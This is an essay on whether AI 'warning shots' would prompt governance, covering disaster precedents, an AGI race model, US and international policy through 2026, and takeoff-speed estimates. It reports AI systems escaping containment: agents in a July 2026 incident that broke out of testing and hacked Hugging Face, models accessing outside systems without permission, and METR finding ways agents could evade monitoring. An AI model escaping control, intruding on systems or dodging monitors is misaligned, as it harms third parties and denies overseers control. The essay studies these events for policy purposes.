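| Shock | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
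| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Proposed | Guidelines |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Yes | Nearly ready | Treaty in just over two years |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty in about five years |

AI most clearly meets the condition about borders. People in many countries use the same few models, so one fault could harm all of them at once.

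The cause of an AI disaster would often be much harder to establish than the source of fallout. If AI agents set off a market crash, investigators would have to separate the model's own behaviour from how a company had deployed it and what users had told it to do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents in different ways, so investigators would also have few comparable cases.

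No international body for AI combines technical expertise, the trust of rival powers and experience of drafting treaties, as the IAEA did in 1986. Even the rules for when to alert other countries are immature. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that no earlier work had used real incidents to test whether such criteria would catch what they were meant to.

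As a partial solution, the leading AI companies have set levels of ability at which their models need stronger safeguards. But *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) found that these policies focus on each company's own operations and treat each type of danger separately. They include no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself.

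The political condition may be the hardest to meet. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals in 1986, but neither expected civilian nuclear power to decide the Cold War. Many people in Washington and Beijing expect AI to determine whether the United States or China is stronger.

The five conditions are a reasonable checklist but not an established rule. There are more conditions than cases, so many other lists would fit the same history. The cases are also famous partly because of what followed them. Once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to conclude that the politics must have been favourable. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 is another reason for caution, because it led only to a non-binding action plan even though it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency was in place.

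### What usually happens after disasters

Studies with larger samples give less reason to expect reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011, and how those countries' disaster policies changed in the following years. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as improving early warning. Most reported some improvement, but countries that suffered more or worse disasters than usual reported no more improvement than the others, and if anything slightly less.

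Governments' own scores are a weak measure, since a disaster may make officials judge their preparations more harshly. Countries also differed widely from the average. Chile and Japan both had disasters that were unusually deadly for them, but Chile reported a big improvement and Japan almost none. A country that floods every few years may already have the policies it wants, while a first AI disaster would be new to everyone. Still, Nohrstedt and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a bad enough shock will normally produce reform.

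### Shocks that people ignore or misread

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think it would be a mistake to wait for a warning shot. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that most signs will be easy to dismiss. They recall that around 2010, people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, though only some of the time and in contrived situations, and the response was "a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that by the time a model makes a slightly more competent attempt, people will see it as old news.

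They expect any clear disaster to come from a relatively weak system, because a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt and leave people time to respond. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies might say they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics, or that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick.

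This argument gives little weight to AI systems capable enough to try something frightening but not to succeed at it. A company might catch a system copying itself to an outside server, or sending coded messages to an employee the system had won over. If AI improves gradually, such failures could be possible for years. Even then, different people would find different things alarming. An AI researcher might be terrified by the escape attempt, while a security official might see a fault that the company had found and fixed. The official might worry much more about a model that could hack into power stations.

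Some sceptics expect that even a terrible event would barely change their minds. In a Forecasting Research Institute exercise, people who doubted the danger put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 percent. They said a series of escalating incidents, killing 100,000 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage, would raise their estimate only to 0.25 percent. Perhaps they assumed that governments would respond strongly to such incidents, making a later catastrophe less likely.

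Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism with the response to COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Researchers still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that it did should have stopped the riskiest work, but in August 2025 they found that work continued largely unhindered around the world. They add that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

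In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research on viruses for three years. The lapses had made nobody ill. The government may have acted after such a minor scare because the subject was less political then.

Shocks can also lead to the wrong action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, planned by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted to do beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in much the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them had already prepared to do so.

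People who want to build AI faster could use a shock too. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Americans had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances, but within a year Congress had passed a large education spending programme, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik was a very effective warning shot, and it started a race with the Soviet Union. If Americans learned that a Chinese AI could disable their power grid, many would probably want the United States to build a more capable AI.

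### When the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that even an unmistakable warning shot might not slow a race. In the model, two rivals are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of a working AGI;
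- *S*, the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second;
- π, the probability that the AGI turns out to be safe;
- *D*, the cost of a disaster to each rival;
- *I*, the cost of deploying.

The expected payoffs are

going first = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

going second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term for disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, because an AGI that escapes control harms everyone, no matter who built it. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes it:

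advantage of going first = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* = 0, and let *V* = 100, π = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 300. A rival that goes first can expect to lose 110, and one that goes second can expect to lose 150. Going first is therefore better by 40, although both rivals would be better off if nobody deployed. If a warning shot convinces them that a disaster would be ten times as bad, the expected losses rise to 1,460 and 1,500, and going first is still better by 40.

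Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive, so waiting has a payoff of about zero, and a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection from the other side's mistakes. The incentive to go first can be even stronger if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. A rival that thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the other's has 40 percent gains an extra 0.1*D* by going first, which is 30 when *D* is 300 and 300 when *D* is 3,000. Because this gain grows with *D*, a warning shot would make both rivals hurry.

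These results require strong assumptions. The disaster cancels out only if each rival would suffer as much from the other's mistake as from its own. That is plausible for human extinction, but much less so for the smaller disasters that could serve as warning shots. A company whose AI had crashed a stock market would face lawsuits, and perhaps a ban, that its competitors would escape. The incentive to race also depends on the winner taking most of the prize. If the two rivals shared it equally, *S* would be 0.5, the value of AGI would drop out of the last equation, and going first would bring only the cost.

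Tan also assumes that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead there is a 10 percent chance that the other waits too, in which case both get zero. Going first is still better than waiting by 25 when *D* is 300, but it is worse by 110 when *D* is 3,000. So even a small chance that the other side will hold back can restore the deterrent effect of a very large disaster. Tan's reason for the assumption is that the race is already under way. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a RAND model of the choice before a race begins, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of being first.

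Tan treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but it could also be evidence of how likely one is. If both rivals cut their estimate of π from 50 percent to 5 percent, the expected prize falls from 50 to 5, which is less than the cost of deploying. Under Tan's equations, neither would then want to deploy first.

Governments could also respond to a warning shot by changing the payoffs, which Tan agrees could work. They could require companies to put down a deposit that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the problem completely, which nobody could afford, but a smaller one would help. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, with *D* at 300, that share would have to be about 48 percent for the rivals to wait until deployment was worth the combined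 risk to both of them. It is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing to that, even after a disaster.

### Learning from smaller accidents

Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it helped make the later ones possible. The IAEA's board had preferred guidelines to the treaties Eklund proposed, and the drafters of the 1986 treaties could build on those guidelines. The agency had also started sending teams to review how plants operated, and had set up a group of senior safety advisers the year before Chernobyl.

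In 1989 nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied many of its programmes from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. According to WANO's *35 years of nuclear excellence*, it did not carry out its first international plant review, at Paks in Hungary, until 1992, six years after Chernobyl and thirteen after Three Mile Island.

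AI incidents, including those of 2026, could build capacity in the same way. Governments could use each one to practise sharing information and to test their thresholds for alerting one another. They could also copy methods from other industries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* points out, for example, that European rules for banks count related computer failures together if they have the same underlying cause. Several incidents that look minor on their own can then add up to one that officials have to take seriously.

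But people can learn much less from an accident they can't explain. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with AI companies, which usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

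Organizations also differ in how much they learn from accidents. Western nuclear operators took Three Mile Island seriously because they knew that a similar accident could destroy their industry, but the Soviet industry seems to have learned little from it. Accidents at Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type in 1975 and 1982 had already revealed major weaknesses, and in 1983 staff at a plant in Lithuania discovered the control rod fault that probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor three years later. The Soviet nuclear authorities knew about the design's defects and did little or nothing to fix them.

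## What have governments and the public done as AI has advanced since 2022?

The argument for hope assumes that powerful people will respond to visible signs with safety measures. They have had plenty of signs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Drawing attention to the problem, through a hearing or an open letter, is easy, and so is making a promise. Adopting a binding rule is harder, and putting a measure in place that works in practice, which is the only thing that ends the implementation lag, is harder still.

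### The first two years

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, describes ChatGPT's release as the kind of policy window Kingdon studied. In March 2023, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed.

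In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to let independent experts test new models before release. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories in September and described the commitments as a bridge to government action. On 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. According to the White House (2024), federal agencies reported that they had finished everything due within 270 days on schedule. The agencies were assessing their own progress, and much of the work consisted of writing guidance.

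China already had binding rules. Since August 2023 it had required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, though its regulators cared mainly about political content. In November 2023 both China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration, which was not legally binding, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

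Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and these may have mattered more than the declaration. In late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests were useful, but the institutes needed the companies' permission and could not stop a release. This was far from a full response, though it came in about half the time the earlier example allowed for one.

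### Retreat and advance in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The time budget does not account for the possibility that a safeguard will be revoked before people need it.

In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit, a successor to Bletchley. Both later dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. The new names reflected a shift towards national security, but both institutes kept testing models. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published in July, was mostly about building AI faster and exporting it, but it also had a section on preparing federal agencies to respond to AI incidents.

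Some American states passed AI safety laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a year after vetoing a stronger bill. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. In December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims.

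These laws may not last either. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, the administration wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026. So in 2025 the most important binding AI rules in the United States moved from the federal government to two states, and the federal government began trying to remove them.

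### Early 2026: intervention without an accident

At first, 2026 seemed to continue the earlier trend. The declaration from February's New Delhi summit stressed voluntary measures led by industry, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk. The American delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI.

Within months, however, the same administration was intervening in the release of individual models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June invited companies to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI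 Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

In June, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on stronger security before the models became available again (Fortune, 2026). This was probably the firmest federal action on AI since 2022, and it required neither a disaster nor a new law. It is evidence against the view that governments will do nothing until people die. But it depended on officials choosing to use a power that Congress had created for other purposes, and they could choose differently next time.

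The regular testing arrangements were less impressive. In August the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with the leading companies but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders couldn't tell what tests a model had to pass or what would happen if it failed.

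### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was the kind of event people meant by "warning shots."

The table's day counts start from 22 July, when *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported early calls for regulation.

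| Date | Days | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 1 | White House is monitoring the incident | Attention |
| 28 July | 6 | Heads of OpenAI and Nvidia due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week | Attention |
| 4 August | 13 | News that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its records | Existing law |
| 26 August | 35 | OpenAI publishes its findings and plans | Promise |
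| 10 September | 50 | News of a Senate investigation | Attention |
| 29 September | 69 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Promise |
| 29 September | 69 | Campaigners sue OpenAI in California | Existing law |
| 30 September | 70 | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Attention |
| 4 October | 74 | Trump announces a federal task force | New institution |
| 3 December | 134 | White House announces dates for carrying out the accord | Promise |

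The fastest response with any legal force came from the states. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general told the company to preserve every record of the incident. The states acted quickly because, as with the export controls in June, officials already had the power they needed.

Concern in Congress was bipartisan. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) describes separate inquiries that reflected worry about AI escaping human control. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Kapko (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk. The breach therefore served as a warning shot for at least one influential senator, who connected a limited break-in to a much larger danger.

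Agreeing on a remedy was harder. At the hearing described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. In their lawsuit, the campaigners ask for an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. The company says the case has no merit but accepts that the incident was serious.

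In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised better security, monitoring and alignment, and METR published a separate investigation the same day. In October, METR reported on three weeks of testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, but by the time the results came out, it was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. This is the best example from these months of a measure that changed a company's daily practice, and it took about three months. METR's findings are also a good reason not to assume that the wider system has no gaps.

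*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people best placed to act on the warnings didn't do so until there was an incident.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

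- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to a series of disclosures that included the OpenAI incident, four cases reported by Anthropic in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and a testing incident disclosed by Meta. The July incident probably contributed to the accord, but nobody can say how much it would have achieved alone.

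The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

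Trump also signed an order that day directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If officials call every chatbot a super intelligence, they may find it harder to explain to the public that a superhuman system is close.

The accord did at least get a task force to follow it up, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed a minor incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Practice on minor incidents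 may help it respond better to a serious one.

The September text had no deadlines, but the White House added some on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the January date, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

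If the companies keep to these dates, they will have hired auditors a little over five months after the incident, which compares well with earlier industries. American nuclear operators took almost nine months to set up INPO after Three Mile Island. But INPO inspected all the plants itself, could compare them, and had a federal regulator's backing, whereas each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor. Outside testing was also among the promises of July 2023, so part of the accord adds a date to a promise made three years earlier.

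### Talks between governments

Governments met often about AI in 2026 but made few binding commitments. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Brookings (2026) saw that summer's meetings as evidence of a widening divide between the United States and China. But at a meeting in early September, representatives of all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding framework, backed by the United States, that encourages governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. The same meeting produced the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's benefits for productivity and industry.

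After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these were. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

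That last agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, the White House published the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten understanding can still influence what generals do, but each side can later remember it differently, and nobody can check compliance without a text. The incident channel may be more useful. It could do some of what the notification treaty did after Chernobyl, although having a channel doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

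Britain wants a broader agreement than the White House accord. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Nothing in the accord comes nearly as close to the subject of human-level AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

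The response so far consists of attention and a promised negotiation. Britain will ask the G20 for oversight a year after its members endorsed a light-touch approach. Parliament could pass a domestic law alone, but because the compact comes first, that law has to wait for countries that may never agree.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which turned an argument that had circulated among a few researchers for two decades into a federal bill. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

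The bill has not become law. Congress would have to act very quickly to pass it in its present form, because it expires when the current Congress ends at the start of January 2027. The magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A list of warning traits is difficult to write because common traits would extend the ban to ordinary products, while a ban based on rare traits may come too late. A fire alarm for human-level AI is difficult to find for the same reason. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

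Supporters of such bills will also face well-funded opponents. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had disclosed raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed $140 million. The fundraising suggests that the industry takes the prospect of regulation seriously.

### What the public worries about

Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, but their level of concern then changed little. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 38 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. AI improved greatly between the last two surveys, so public concern doesn't always rise as AI becomes more capable.

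It may have become more intense since. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which voters' net opinion of AI (positive views minus negative ones) was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

People can want rules for AI without expecting human-level AI. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, which Transformer also cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. The low ranking doesn't necessarily mean people dismiss the risk, since someone who thinks extinction is quite possible may still worry more about next month's wages. A third of the Swedes in the 2024 survey expected superintelligent machines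 beyond human control, which suggests that many people find the idea plausible. Most of them don't act on it, though. A "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Far more people acted on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

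Politicians and companies had expected public opposition to data centres. Seven technology companies had signed a non-binding White House pledge to cover their data centres' energy needs without passing the cost on to consumers, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. Trump said data centres "need some PR help". On the day of the September accord, he again backed rapid construction despite local concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Voters opposed that position five weeks later.

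A town's refusal to permit a data center is more binding than anything in the accord. But the votes are almost no evidence of whether residents think human-level AI is near, and a company can usually build somewhere else. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might delay human-level AI. People worried about their electricity bills would then have lengthened the warning interval without meaning to.

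### Two readings of the record

An optimist can fairly say that the pessimists underestimated governments. Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier misbehaviour by AI models as a collective shrug. The July incident did far less harm than Chernobyl, yet within ten weeks it led to legal demands from 15 states, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit, and helped bring rival companies into a common accord. The June export controls came before the incident. Muehlhauser's second premise does not require elites to respond well the first time, and officials who have dealt with several small incidents may respond faster to a large one.

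A pessimist can answer that nearly all of this was voluntary, and that AI kept advancing in the meantime. Between July and November, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness rose about ninefold. One test exaggerates the pace, but the company had also moved on to a new generation of models. The most demanding federal rule of 2023 no longer exists, and the state laws that partly replaced it do not give governments a clear view of how companies use AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

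This record supports the pessimist on rules and working safeguards, and the optimist on attention and promises. Officials also responded faster where they could use existing law. Export controls and demands to preserve evidence took only weeks, while the accord had to begin with companies agreeing to set up teams. Most of what officials did in 2026 was a response to hacking, a danger they already understood. Better monitoring of AI agents would also help with superhuman systems, but a government that deals quickly with a break-in may still be slow to recognise that AI systems are taking over the research that produces their successors.

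## How long might the gap between human-level and superhuman AI last?

In the time budget, each extra year between human-level and superhuman AI makes up for a year of delay. Estimates of the gap range from minutes to centuries. People disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development, and they mean different things by "slow takeoff."

### What counts as slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. Later writers often call a takeoff of several years slow, although Bostrom would have called it moderate.

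In 2018 Christiano suggested defining slow takeoff in terms of world economic output. Takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" ends before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles" begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3 percent. So even a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, would bring the fastest growth in history. AI Impacts checked whether the economy had ever doubled in some period without first having doubled in a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. One of the two cases coincided with the beginning of agriculture, but the estimates for those times are very rough.

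Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought AI would be able to make the economy grow by perhaps 50 percent in a year before it could double the economy in a year, and that these two points were probably years apart. In a slow takeoff, people would see AI transform industries and armies while it was still worse than humans at many things. Most of this extra warning would come before human-level AI, so it adds to the lead time rather than to the gap.

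One objection is that small differences in ability can have enormous consequences. Chimpanzees, for example, are fairly similar to humans but have no science or industry. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while companies try to make even their early AI systems useful, though he accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the historical pattern. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could grow by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case people would get no warning from growth figures.

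A takeoff can also meet Christiano's condition and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. When AI produces as much as all humans do, total output doubles within the next year. Four years earlier, AI produces only about 1 percent as much as humans. Over those four years, growth in AI output alone nearly doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past double, so the takeoff counts as slow. But two years before AI matches human output, it produces only 11 percent as much.

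Calling a takeoff "slow" also doesn't tell us when it will begin. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that people use "slow" to mean smooth, and argues that a smooth takeoff could well reach powerful AI sooner than a sudden one. This is plausible because companies can spend the money they make from useful early systems on building better ones.

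### What researchers have guessed

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2012–2013 survey about this gap. Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then estimate the probability that, within two years and within 30 years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

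| Group | Invited | Answered | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 15 percent | 90 percent |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 5 percent | 50 percent |
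| All | 549 | 170 | 10 percent | 75 percent |

The overall figure of 75 percent is high largely because of people who had attended conferences on AGI, who made up 42 percent of the sample and were by far the most confident. The most-cited authors put the chance at only 50 percent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) similarly criticized the survey because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. This criticism applies less to the two-year figure, which was low in every group.

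These opinions predate most of the modern progress in AI, but Katja Grace has since asked nearly the same question in her surveys. Respondents to the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. The median was 10 percent again in 2022 and 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For 30 years after HLMI, the median was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in both later surveys.

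The two-year figure is oddly stable. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts for HLMI much earlier without changing their view of what would follow. Grace's surveys also set a higher bar for human level than Müller and Bostrom did, which should leave a shorter gap, but the median was still 10 percent. Many respondents may have chosen 10 percent because it sounds like "unlikely", without working out an estimate.

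The same researchers gave a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. They thought explosive progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. These views are consistent if huge numbers of machines only as clever as people could greatly speed up science.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks about the time from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligence. The median forecast was 42 months when 283 people had answered, and 30 months when 320 had. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability on gaps of less than about eight months and another quarter on gaps of more than ten years. They chose to answer a question about superintelligence, so they may take the idea more seriously than most researchers do.

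### A model of AI improving AI

The surveys don't explain what would make the gap short. The usual answer is an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues set out a simple model of one. It assumes that AI does all the research at an AI company and that the company's computing power stays fixed. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for example how efficiently it uses computing power, and let *E* be the effective amount of research labour. Then

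d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

The number λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives

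growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β),

where *c* is a constant. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

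The effect of *r* is easiest to see when β is 1, so that *r* equals λ. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months because recent estimates suggest that better software alone doubles training efficiency about that often.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine | Pace after nine doublings |
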